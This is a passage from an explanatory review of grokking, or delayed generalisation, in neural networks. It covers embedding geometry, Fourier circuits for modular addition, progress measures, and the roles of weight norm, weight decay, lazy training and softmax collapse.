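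AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, compared networks with and without trainable embeddings. When they entered the two numbers directly as numerical values, the network's training and held-out accuracy on modular addition rose together, but the network failed to generalise on modular multiplication. With embeddings, it learned both tasks, and generalised on multiplication only after a delay. The parallelogram theory could explain this result. Numerical values are already evenly spaced along a line, which suits addition but not multiplication, while a network with embeddings has to learn a suitable arrangement.

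They also found that this search might be slow because the loss changes a symbol's embedding only when the symbol appears in the current batch, and because the embeddings received smaller updates than the network's other weights. Raising the embeddings' learning rate above that of the other weights made the network generalise sooner, in line with the toy maps.

### Putting the decoder back

The effective theory uses the Euclidean distance between totals, but what matters is whether the decoder treats them alike. In a toy network trained on modular addition, Liu and colleagues found that the decoder divided the plane into wedges and gave the same answer throughout each wedge, even for totals that were far apart. A better theory would base distance on how differently the decoder treats two totals, but it would then need to describe the decoder.

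The RQI can also mislead when embeddings have many dimensions. The first coordinate might form a perfect line while the others remain random. The RQI would then be close to zero, yet the network could generalise well if its decoder ignored the random coordinates. The index also requires researchers to know the ideal arrangement beforehand. They can list every equation that arrangement should satisfy for addition, but nobody can write such a list for most real tasks.

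Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, added a simple decoder to the theory. They trained networks to recognise relations among 30 numbers, such as whether two of them leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Numbers with the same remainder should ideally share one embedding. For two such numbers that are already close together, let r be half the distance between their embeddings and a the slope of the decoder there, which determines how strongly its output changes with its input. In one dimension, their equations are

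da/dt = −2η_dec · a · r²

dr/dt = −η_emb · a² · r

where η_dec and η_emb are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. Either change can remove the error. If r reaches zero, the embeddings merge, and whatever the network learns about one number then applies to the other. If a reaches zero, the decoder gives both numbers the same output although their embeddings remain apart, and the force pulling them together vanishes.

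The quantity a²/(2η_dec) − r²/η_emb stays constant, so the embeddings merge if it starts positive and the decoder flattens if it starts negative. With a and r both starting at 1, the embeddings merge only if they learn more than twice as fast as the decoder. If the quantity is exactly zero, a and r both shrink ever more slowly, with r falling roughly as one over the square root of time. Runs near this border should therefore take a long time to settle, which may help to explain why grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation on the toy maps.

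The experiments in *GenEFT* do not confirm this formula. The formula depends on the ratio of the two learning rates, so a higher embedding rate should always help. Baek and colleagues instead report that networks generalise when the product of the rates is below about 10⁻⁷, so a higher embedding rate makes generalisation less likely. They present this border as agreeing with the theory, but it has the wrong slope.

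*Neural Embeddings Evolve as Interacting Particles* (Mehta, Liu and Tegmark) used a second neural network to infer the forces between embeddings in networks performing addition. Over short distances, the attraction had the quadratic form that the effective theory assumes, but there was also a repulsion, which the theory lacks. *Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) studied modular addition with two-dimensional embeddings, which organised themselves into grids and circles. A simulation of particles with two simple pairwise forces, one that clusters embeddings and one that aligns them, produced the same structures.

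### Why memorisation comes first

The effective theory can't describe a network that has memorised its data, because the theory assumes that the decoder is injective. With an injective decoder, zero training loss means that the embeddings already form the parallelograms implied by the training data. A network that fits its training examples with scattered embeddings therefore violates the assumption. The theory gives the time that structure takes to form from the start of training, and grokking occurs when the decoder fits the examples sooner than that. This leaves open why the decoder is usually faster and what keeps the embeddings moving once the training error is almost zero.

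Yuandong Tian, who was not part of the group behind the account of low-loss regions, answers both questions for networks with one hidden layer in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025). A hidden layer learns from an error signal that reaches it through the output weights. These weights start out random, so the signal is mostly noise at first. During this memorisation stage, the hidden layer hardly changes, while the output layer learns to fit the training answers using the hidden layer's random features.

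Once the output layer has fitted the answers, weight decay leaves a small error, as in the theory of Pracher and colleagues. This error sends a weak but useful signal back to the hidden layer. For each training example, the signal pushes the hidden layer's response towards its responses to other examples with the same answer. The effective theory assumes a pull of this kind, whereas in this account it follows from the training equations. In a test on addition modulo 71, with 40% of the table used for training, the output weights changed first and the hidden weights later. The networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero.

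The explanation also suggests a way to shorten the delay. If the output weights start at zero, they add no noise, and the useful signal reaches the hidden layer from the beginning. Yuandong Tian found that this sped up learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes a similar sequence. In "lazy" training, a network fits its data while its internal features stay close to their starting values. Grokking occurs when the network trains this way first and learns better features only later. The delay before it generalises depends on how much the task requires new features and how fast the network learns them.

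Experiments by Xu and colleagues show that leaving the lazy stage late can't be the whole cause of the delay, though it may contribute. They tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one example changes the network's answers to others, and which stays nearly constant during lazy training. The kernel changed in much the same way with all four embeddings, although only two of them led to grokking. Grokking also still occurred after the researchers carefully tuned the size of the starting weights, which affects how lazy training is.

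Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, concentrates on what happens after memorisation and illustrates it with a model that has only two weights:

answer = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

A simple model with two weights multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), the model quickly reaches about (0, 2), where it answers 1 + 1 correctly but gives 2 for 3 + 1. Weight decay then slowly moves it along the line of perfect fits to the smallest weights, (1, 1), which add any two numbers correctly. Musat proves that larger networks behave similarly when weight decay is very weak. The training loss keeps the weights close to a perfect fit, while weight decay moves them in the direction that shrinks them fastest while preserving that fit.

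Musat used this result to simulate embeddings with a decoder that is always optimal for their current positions. The simulated network learned addition modulo 37 from 70% of the examples. Its training loss was zero from the beginning, but its held-out accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps. Accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 steps, by which time the embeddings had formed circles. Embeddings can therefore still improve when the decoder is fast, as long as weight decay continues to favour arrangements that smaller weights can decode. The proof covers squared-error loss but not the loss most classifiers use, and it can't explain the original division run, which generalised without weight decay.

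## What changes inside a transformer before its test accuracy rises?

In Musat's simulation, the embeddings of a network learning modular addition ended up on circles, which suit the task because the numbers also wrap around. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a trained transformer and found that it adds numbers by turning them into angles. They could then measure how much of this method was already in place earlier in training, while test accuracy was still low.

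### Adding numbers by adding angles

Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table. Its embedding places each number a at an angle on a circle, stored as a cosine and a sine:

angle of a = 2πka / 113

The whole number k is the frequency, which says how many times the angle goes around the circle as a runs through all 113 values. To add two angles x and y, the network multiplies and combines the stored values:

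cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The attention layer and the layer of neurons after it compute these products. The output weights then score each possible answer c by how close its angle is to that of a + b. If all frequencies count equally, the score is

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

When c is the right answer, every cosine in the sum equals 1, its maximum.

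The sum 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12 can be worked by hand. At frequency 1, each step of 1 adds 30°, so 9 is at 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 is at 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of 2.

With one frequency, however, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score almost as high as 2. Adding frequency 5, at which each number is 150° further round, separates them:

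| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The trained transformer used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. Four other runs that differed only in random seed used three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies varied between runs.

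Nanda and colleagues tested this account by writing the network's outputs as a sum of waves and removing some of them. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five key frequencies. It fell by 70% when they kept only those five, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

### A gradual change behind a sudden one

The same deletions give two progress measures, which are quantities computed from the network's internals that change before its held-out accuracy does. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the outputs. It falls once the angle method begins to work, even if the rest of the network still interferes. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. It is low when the network has memorised its answers, because it then barely uses those frequencies, and it rises as the network starts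 using the angle method for the training examples too.

The measures divide the main run into three stages:

| Stage | Passes through the data | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

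For 8,000 passes, the network built the circuit that would later solve the task, but the loss and accuracy curves showed almost no sign of it. Held-out accuracy stayed low because the part of the network that had memorised the training data was still adding noise to the answers. During cleanup, weight decay removed that part and held-out accuracy jumped.

Grokking is therefore less sudden than the accuracy curve makes it look. But the jump is not merely an artefact of how accuracy is measured, because the held-out loss also dropped suddenly and the weights changed faster during cleanup than before it.

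Pearce and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a simpler task. They trained a network to determine whether the first three digits of a 30-digit binary string contained an odd number of 1s. Most of the network's weights moved smoothly from a memorising solution to a general one. Held-out accuracy rose sharply when weight decay removed the last weights connected to the 27 irrelevant digits.

The progress measures do not predict when test accuracy will jump. All five of Nanda and colleagues' runs had memorised the training data by about pass 1,400, but they reached the later stages at different times.

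### Circles and effective dimension

Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted its embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most (the first two principal components). The plot showed no structure while the network was only memorising. When the network reached perfect held-out accuracy, the embeddings of the numbers lay on a circle.

They also measured how many directions the embeddings occupied, using the effective dimension:

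D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along principal component i. Embeddings spread evenly over ten directions have D = 10, and a single perfect circle has D = 2. Across 100 seeds, D rose until the network generalised and then fell steeply. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network generalises when it finds a low-dimensional structure, and that the decoder then ignores the remaining directions.

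The circle seems to appear later than Nanda and colleagues' circuit, which was forming long before held-out accuracy rose. The two findings are compatible because a plot of the two largest directions can't show a circle that is still small compared with the noise. Nanda and colleagues also found that their model's embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during cleanup, which fits the late fall in D.

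The fall comes later in some networks than in others. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) kept training simple feed-forward networks on addition modulo 59 long after they had generalised. In the runs that generalised fastest, a measure much like D was about 50 when held-out accuracy passed 90% and about 7 at the end of training. The fall typically lagged generalisation by 18,000 steps, roughly as long as the network had taken to generalise. In a small transformer, 87% of the compression came before generalisation. Adding LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network, cut this to 25%. The percentages are rough because the comparison used few seeds, but they show that a network can generalise while its embeddings are still far from their final, compact form.

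Circular embeddings do not guarantee generalisation. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network without weight decay. It began to generalise, then went back to memorising, even though its embeddings were periodic. Conversely, some feed-forward networks solve modular addition with less circular embeddings.

### Can geometry give an early warning?

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looked for a warning sign in the layer just before the output. The measure treats all held-out examples with the same answer as a class and compares two distances:

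ILDR = average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance of examples from their own class centre

The ratio rises when examples with the same answer move together and examples with different answers move apart. Golwala flagged a run when the ratio exceeded 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the flag came an average of 950 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. The networks took between 4,200 and 5,900 steps to pass 95%. On combining permutations of five objects, the flag came 14,800 steps before the network grokked at step 20,200.

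The flag's lead over test accuracy disappeared when 40% or 50% of the table was available for training. Golwala attributes this to geometry and accuracy improving together when data is plentiful. But the runs don't test that explanation, because the two networks generalised at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the flag could not trigger before step 3,000.

Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking, so a better test of a proposed precursor is whether its timing helps predict when grokking occurs. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examined another proposed precursor, a measure of synchronisation, and retracted an earlier claim about it. Across all 179 runs that grokked, synchronisation came before grokking on average, but memorisation came even earlier. The timing of synchronisation barely helped predict the timing of grokking.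 In eight of nine tasks, the gap between synchronisation and grokking varied more from seed to seed than the grokking time itself.

Golwala's results on this test are mixed. In the eight multiplication runs, the lead varied about half as much as the grokking time (standard deviations of 250 and about 470 steps), so the flag provided some information. In five further runs, the lead varied only slightly less than the grokking time (about 600 steps against 720). The accuracy of those five networks 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7% to 99%.

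### Changing the geometry

Golwala also changed the training settings when ILDR flagged that grokking was coming. Tripling weight decay lowered the average grokking time from about 5,570 steps to 5,000, while cutting weight decay to a tenth raised the average to about 16,270. With a tenth of the learning rate, two of three networks failed to grok within 20,000 steps. Golwala takes this as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition for generalisation. However, the interventions did not change the geometry directly. Weight decay and learning rate also affect grokking anyway, and Golwala did not test the same changes at another time for comparison.

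*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) intervenes directly on the geometry by adding a penalty to the loss for any variation in a hidden layer outside the d directions in which it varies most, where the experimenter chooses d. The penalty starts after an initial period of normal training. Feed-forward networks learning addition modulo 97 took 362,100 steps to grok without the penalty and 6,900 with it, a 52-fold speed-up. Transformers on the same task sped up twofold, from 66,400 steps to 33,000. Setting d to eight or less made grokking slower and less reliable than using a larger d. Starting the penalty at step 500 or 1,000 also worked less well than waiting until step 2,000, and penalties that were too strong could prevent grokking.

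This is much better evidence that geometry matters, but it doesn't show that low dimension causes generalisation. The best results came with d = 64, which is half of the layer's 128 directions and far more than a few circles require, so the penalty may work as a general pressure against memorising. Dimension fell before grokking in every run, but the fall was clearly not enough by itself. In the networks trained without the penalty, the dimension of the deepest hidden layer had already halved by step 25,000, yet they grokked only after at least 250,000 steps.

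Kazanskii and Truong measured different things, so Kazanskii's finding that the fall comes first does not necessarily contradict Truong's long lag. Kazanskii timed when the dimension of a hidden layer had halved and required nearly perfect held-out accuracy for grokking. Truong timed when the embeddings had almost finished compressing and required only 90% accuracy. Both differences make the fall appear earlier relative to grokking in Kazanskii's results than in Truong's.

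### Measures built with hindsight

A more basic limitation of restricted loss as a warning sign is that nobody could have calculated it during the run. Nanda and colleagues needed the network's key frequencies, which differ between seeds, and they had to finish training to find them. They mention a version that avoids part of the problem by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest. It gives broadly similar curves without requiring the key frequencies, but the researcher still has to know that the network computes with waves.

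Even with full hindsight, such measures sometimes change only shortly before the held-out loss does. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted restricted loss to a task in which a network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. In the four runs they checked, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 passes before the ordinary held-out loss, after a plateau of thousands of passes.

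Several newer measures can be computed without knowing the final circuit. ILDR requires only labelled held-out examples, as does a measure in *Tracing the Path to Grokking* of how much held-out accuracy varies when random units are switched off. This variation increases before grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a property of the loss surface around the current weights. On tasks that involve following simple commands and matching brackets, it gives a warning when this property exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

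*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) applied one set of measures to modular addition, permutations and a task like Pearce and colleagues' 1s and 0s. The main measure, the critical dimension, is roughly the smallest number of random directions in which flat boundaries can still separate the classes. A lower value means a more robust representation. Before test accuracy began to rise, the critical dimension had already gone through 5% to 50% of its total fall on held-out examples, and 20% to 80% on training examples. Hidden progress is therefore not limited to the angle method. The result also counts against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay fixed until grokking begins.

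The representation does not always improve during the delay before test accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues repeated a known example of grokking on handwritten digits, which uses unusually large starting weights and only 1,000 training images. During the delay, the critical dimension rose and the representation became worse. With ordinary settings, the representation did not deteriorate and there was no delay.

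Lin and Wang found hidden change in their odd-and-even task with a different method. They saved copies of the network throughout the plateau, changed each copy's weight decay slightly for 500 passes, then restored the original value and waited for the copy to generalise. Early in the plateau, the effect on the generalisation time followed no stable pattern. Later, raising the weight decay consistently made generalisation come sooner and lowering it delayed generalisation, in proportion to the change. This consistent response appeared about 4,000 passes before held-out accuracy reached 90%, although the overall size of the weights had hardly changed. Lin and Wang chose the 30 runs from a pool of 1,000 for their long plateau and sharp rise, so the pattern may not hold for less typical runs. The method also works only in hindsight, because each copy has to finish grokking before the researcher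 knows how the change affected it.

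## What does weight decay do, and can grokking happen without it?

The role of weight decay is unclear from the evidence so far. Lin and Wang got networks to generalise earlier by raising it slightly, and Yuandong Tian's networks grokked with a little weight decay but not without it. However, the original division run generalised without any. The best-known explanation is that weight decay shrinks the weights to a size at which networks generalise.

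### Two loss curves

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues measured how the training loss and the held-out loss depend on the weight norm. They trained the network at many fixed norms, rescaling its weights to the chosen norm after every step, and recorded both losses at the end of each run. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high when the weights are too small to fit the examples and near zero at all larger norms. The held-out loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near some norm w_c.

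Grokking can occur when a network starts with a norm w₀ above w_c, where the training loss is flat but the held-out loss is high. The network quickly finds a solution near its starting norm that fits only the training examples. The norm then shrinks exponentially under weight decay, and the network generalises when it reaches w_c:

w₀ · e^(−γt) = w_c

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

If the starting norm is twice w_c, the delay is (ln 2)/γ, which is 23.1 units of time for γ = 0.03 and 0.69 units for γ = 1. A unit of time is 1/(learning rate) steps, so at a learning rate of 0.0003 these delays are about 77,000 and 2,300 steps. Without weight decay, the delay is infinite. A network that starts below w_c should generalise promptly whatever the weight decay.

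Liu and colleagues tested this by training a student network to imitate a teacher network with random weights, using 100 examples. Held-out loss was lowest at a weight norm close to the one standard initialisation produces, so doubling the student's starting weights made w₀/w_c roughly 2.

| Student's starting weights | γ = 0 | γ = 0.03 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the standard size | generalises early | generalises early | generalises early |
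| Twice the standard size | does not generalise | groks | generalises sooner |

With doubled weights and γ between 0.03 and 1, the time to fit the training examples did not depend on weight decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts.

### Grokking on images, reviews and molecules

The two curves also suggest how to produce grokking on ordinary data. Larger starting weights put the network on the right-hand side of the U, and fewer training examples make the U narrower.

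| Data | Task | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | recognise handwritten digits | 1,000 of 60,000 | enlarged | fits quickly, generalises much later |
| IMDb | judge whether film reviews are positive | 1,000 | 6 times standard | fits within 100 steps, starts to generalise around step 1,000 |
| QM9 | predict a property of small molecules | 200 | 3 times standard | held-out loss drops around step 10,000 |

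The IMDb and QM9 networks did not grok with standard starting weights. On the full IMDb dataset, the training and test loss curves had similar shapes, so there was no region where a network could do well on the training examples and badly on the test examples. The delayed improvement on IMDb was less abrupt than on arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues concede that this method "seems a bit artificial", because networks learning arithmetic grok from standard starting weights. They attribute the difference to the representation. For arithmetic modulo p, the decoder has to learn roughly p² separate examples if the embeddings are scattered, but if they lie on a line it only has to distinguish about p totals, which it can do with smaller weights. A starting norm that suits scattered embeddings is therefore too large for orderly ones. In the transformer setup of Nanda and colleagues, the norm rose while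 the network memorised and fell below its starting value when the network generalised. Starting with smaller weights and keeping the norm constant made training and held-out accuracy rise almost together.

Recognizing digits depends much less on the representation than learning arithmetic does. A network can reach about 95% accuracy on digits from raw images, while a network learning arithmetic with scattered embeddings does no better than guessing.

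The QM9 network generalised without weight decay, which the formula rules out. Liu and colleagues infer that some form of implicit regularisation was responsible, meaning that the training process itself favoured simpler solutions, but they do not identify which form.

### Holding the norm fixed

The weight norm and the network's features both change during grokking, so a falling norm could be a side effect. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

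Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first found what looks like a threshold in the weight norm. In feed-forward networks learning addition modulo 59, the norm at grokking was always about 55, varying by 1–2% across training fractions from 0.30 to 0.65. With stronger weight decay, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold but left that norm almost unchanged.

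They then held the norm at a chosen value from the end of memorisation onwards by rescaling all the weights after every step:

| Held norm, relative to the usual norm at grokking | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks could grok at every one of these norms, so none of them was a threshold. What changed was the delay, which grew exponentially over most of the range:

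delay ∝ e^(kρ), with k ≈ 7.5

where ρ is the held norm relative to the usual one. Each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubled the delay. None of the networks held at 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps, so an experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that a large norm prevents generalisation.

A larger norm also makes each update smaller relative to the weights. This might slow learning by itself, but the effect seems too weak to explain the delay. From the lowest norm to the highest, the relative size of an update fell by a factor of about 1.5, while the delay grew 19-fold. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

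The slow runs, held at large weight norms, are stronger evidence than the fast ones that the norm itself affects grokking time. Runs held below the usual norm behaved like runs with stronger weight decay, so Truong and colleagues do not count their speed as a separate effect. But no weight-decay setting they tried kept a network at the large norms that produced the long delays. The norm also had to stay large to produce those delays. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterward, changed the grokking time by no more than about 15%, because the norm drifted back.

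This control over timing depends on the architecture. In a small transformer with LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied much more, and only the norm of the output weights stayed nearly constant. Holding any one group of weights at a larger norm at most doubled the time to grokking. Without LayerNorm, the exponential relationship returned and was about twice as steep as in the feed-forward network.

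Large weights plausibly matter because they produce large outputs. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) traces the delay to the size of the scores a network gives to possible answers. When the right answer already scores much higher than the others, the loss is close to zero, so training does little to improve the network's features. This also fits the LayerNorm result, because LayerNorm stops the weights before it from setting the size of the scores.

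### How fast weight decay works

If weight decay sets the pace, the product of weight decay and grokking time should stay constant. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) provides a direct check, from a network that learned modular addition and multiplication together:

| Weight decay | Steps to generalise on addition | Weight decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8,100 |
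| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| 0 | never | – |

Between 0.1 and 0.5, the product varies by only about 20% while the grokking time changes sixfold. At 1.0, the grokking time no longer falls in proportion to weight decay. Other networks depart from the formula at lower weight decay. In a feed-forward network described in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, shortened the grokking time only 4.4-fold, from 10,100 steps to 2,300. At 0.3 and above, the weights shrank almost to zero and held-out accuracy stayed at chance.

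The formula also leaves out details of the training method. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the late stage of training exactly for linear models with momentum, a common technique in which each update carries over a fraction β of the previous one. When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to

(1 − β) / (η · γ)

where η is the learning rate. At a given learning rate, momentum of 0.9 therefore makes the delay ten times shorter than no momentum. This is one reason why the same weight decay can have different effects in different experiments. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) gives an extreme case. The best weight decay was 0.001 for a feed-forward network trained by simple gradient descent and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW, a method that adapts the step size of each weight.

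Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, estimated the critical weight decay, the value that separates runs that mostly memorise from runs that mostly grok, for four architectures learning addition modulo 97:

| Architecture | Critical weight decay | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba (a state-space network) | 0.0144 | 0.0106–0.0159 |
| Transformer | 0.0158 | 0.0109–0.0200 |
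| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.0365 | 0.0299–0.0473 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.0511 | 0.0495–0.0591 |

Grokking is therefore not specific to transformers or to attention. But the critical values depend on how long the networks train as well as on the architecture, as does the border between memorisation and grokking on the maps. Doubling the training time should roughly halve the critical values, so a transformer just below 0.0158 may still grok if trained for longer. Verma also got a lower estimate, 0.0077, for a transformer of the same size in a separate set of runs that pooled four arithmetic operations.

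Above the critical value, the transformer grokked about 13 times faster when weight decay was raised from 0.1 to 2.0, taking 83 passes through the data instead of 1,090. At a weight decay of 10, all the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which inputs to combine) collapsed to the same pattern, and the network failed to learn the task.

Verma also clipped the weight norm once, part-way through training, in networks with LayerNorm, and every network that completed training still grokked. This is consistent with the experiments of Truong and colleagues, in which the norm also mattered little when it was changed only once or when the network had LayerNorm.

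### What drives the features to change

The shrinking norm explains the timing without saying how features improve. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, weight decay matters because of the small training error it leaves behind. They treat the correct answers as a sum of simple patterns, such as the waves in modular addition. For a network with one hidden layer and squared-error loss, the fraction of each pattern that remains as error after memorisation is

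fraction left = 2γ / (Λ + 2γ)

where Λ measures how easily a change in the weights can adjust the output along that pattern, and γ is weight decay in suitably scaled units. With γ = 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 1 leaves an error of about 2%, while one with Λ = 0.02 leaves 50%. The error is therefore largest for the patterns that the current features represent worst, and it pushes the features to represent them better.

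In this theory, weight decay also weakens the features, so Λ eventually settles where the two effects balance. If weight decay is too strong, Λ settles too low for the network to answer held-out examples correctly. If weight decay is zero, no error remains to drive the change once the network has fitted its training examples.

Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 97 by tracking the neural tangent kernel. Wave-like patterns in the kernel kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy did not rise for much of that time. The theory follows one pattern at a time and assumes without proof that correcting an error strengthens the matching features.

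The prediction for zero weight decay also depends on the network fitting its training data completely before its features have changed enough to generalise. If the fit stays imperfect for longer, the training error can keep changing the features until the network generalises, even without weight decay.

### Grokking while the norm rises

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar and colleagues obtained grokking without weight decay. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using squared-error loss and plain gradient descent. The weight norm rose during training, so the network cannot have generalised by reducing its norm.

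Their explanation is the shift from lazy to rich training. A lazy network behaves as if its output were a straight-line function of its weights:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + slope at w₀ · (w − w₀)

The slope acts as the features, and in this approximation it never changes. A network stays close to the approximation if small changes in its weights are enough to fit the data. Multiplying the output by a large constant α makes small changes sufficient. With α = 100, the unscaled output has to change by only 0.01 to change the network's answer by 1, so the weights barely move. Large starting weights can also make a network lazy.

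Kumar and colleagues followed the process in detail using a task whose answer depends on the square of a single hidden combination of the inputs. The network's initial features were much better suited to straight-line functions than to squares, so it fitted the training examples partly with a straight-line function, which made its held-out error rise. The error fell only after 1,000 to 2,000 passes, as the hidden units began to align with the right combination. Starting with features better suited to squares shortened the delay.

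This offers another reading of the *Omnigrok* experiments. Kumar and colleagues repeated the MNIST and teacher–student tests with the same enlarged starting weights but a smaller α, and the delay disappeared. Changing α also removed the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. A large starting norm therefore does not cause grokking by itself, but it can do so by making the network lazy. Both these results and the held-norm experiments suggest that the weights matter through the size of the network's output.

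The two explanations can also work together. Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved this for several settings with large starting weights and weak weight decay in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). Early in training, the network behaves like a lazy network and is biased towards solutions that overfit. Later, weight decay biases it towards solutions that generalise. They note that the later bias can also come from other sources, such as a tendency to widen the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, though the transition may then be less sharp.

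Xu and colleagues' comparison of embeddings showed that a lazy start does not account for every case. Kumar and colleagues' modular addition example used squared-error loss and a single hidden layer, so it does not explain why deeper networks trained with cross-entropy loss so often fail to generalise without weight decay.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that many of these failures come from rounding errors. Classifiers usually turn their scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

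probability of answer y = e^(z_y) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. In exact arithmetic, it is never zero, because the wrong answers always have some probability. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1. So if the right answer's score is about 16 higher than every other score, the wrong answers are lost from the sum used to compute its probability. The computed probability is then 1, the loss is 0, and the right answer no longer contributes to the weight updates. The same happens at a lead of about 7 with 16-bit numbers and 36 with 64-bit numbers. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

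Training pushes networks towards this point because they can lower the loss by scaling up their scores, without learning anything. If the correct answer scores 2 and the only alternative scores 0, the correct answer has a probability of 88%. Doubling both scores raises this to 98% without changing the network's answer. In many networks, making all the weights larger has this effect. Prieto and colleagues found that once the networks had fitted their training data, the updates to the output layers pointed largely in the direction of the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

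They tested the explanation in several ways, all without weight decay:

- **More precise numbers.** On modular addition with enough training data, networks began to generalise and stopped when softmax collapse set in. With 64-bit numbers in the softmax, this happened later than with 32-bit numbers, and held-out accuracy rose further. With only 40% of the table for training, however, collapse came before any progress even at 64 bits.
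- **A gentler softmax.** They replaced e^z with a function that grows much more slowly, z + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − z) for negative ones. With this function, called StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked while their weight norm rose substantially.
- **Updates that do not enlarge the weights.** Their ⊥Grad method removes the part of each update that points along the existing weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting.

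In a further test, they removed the right answer's contribution to the updates. This stopped generalisation in much the same way as softmax collapse.

On this account, weight decay counteracts the growth of the weights during training. At first, larger weights lower the loss by more than they raise the weight decay penalty, so the network's scores keep growing. Once the two effects balance, only updates that change the answers remain useful, and the network starts to generalise. ⊥Grad avoids this delay because it prevents the growth from the start.

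The account also explains why Kumar and colleagues did not need weight decay. They used squared-error loss, which rises when scores exceed their target values. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in these squared-error settings, so avoiding softmax collapse is not always enough for generalisation.

The StableMax result supports the claim that grokking can occur without weight decay more strongly than the claim that rounding errors were the only obstacle. StableMax prevents the errors, but it also changes the loss the network minimises and may steer training towards different solutions. Using more precise numbers changes less, so it isolates the effect of rounding better, but it helped only when there was enough training data.

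### Can rounding errors also help?

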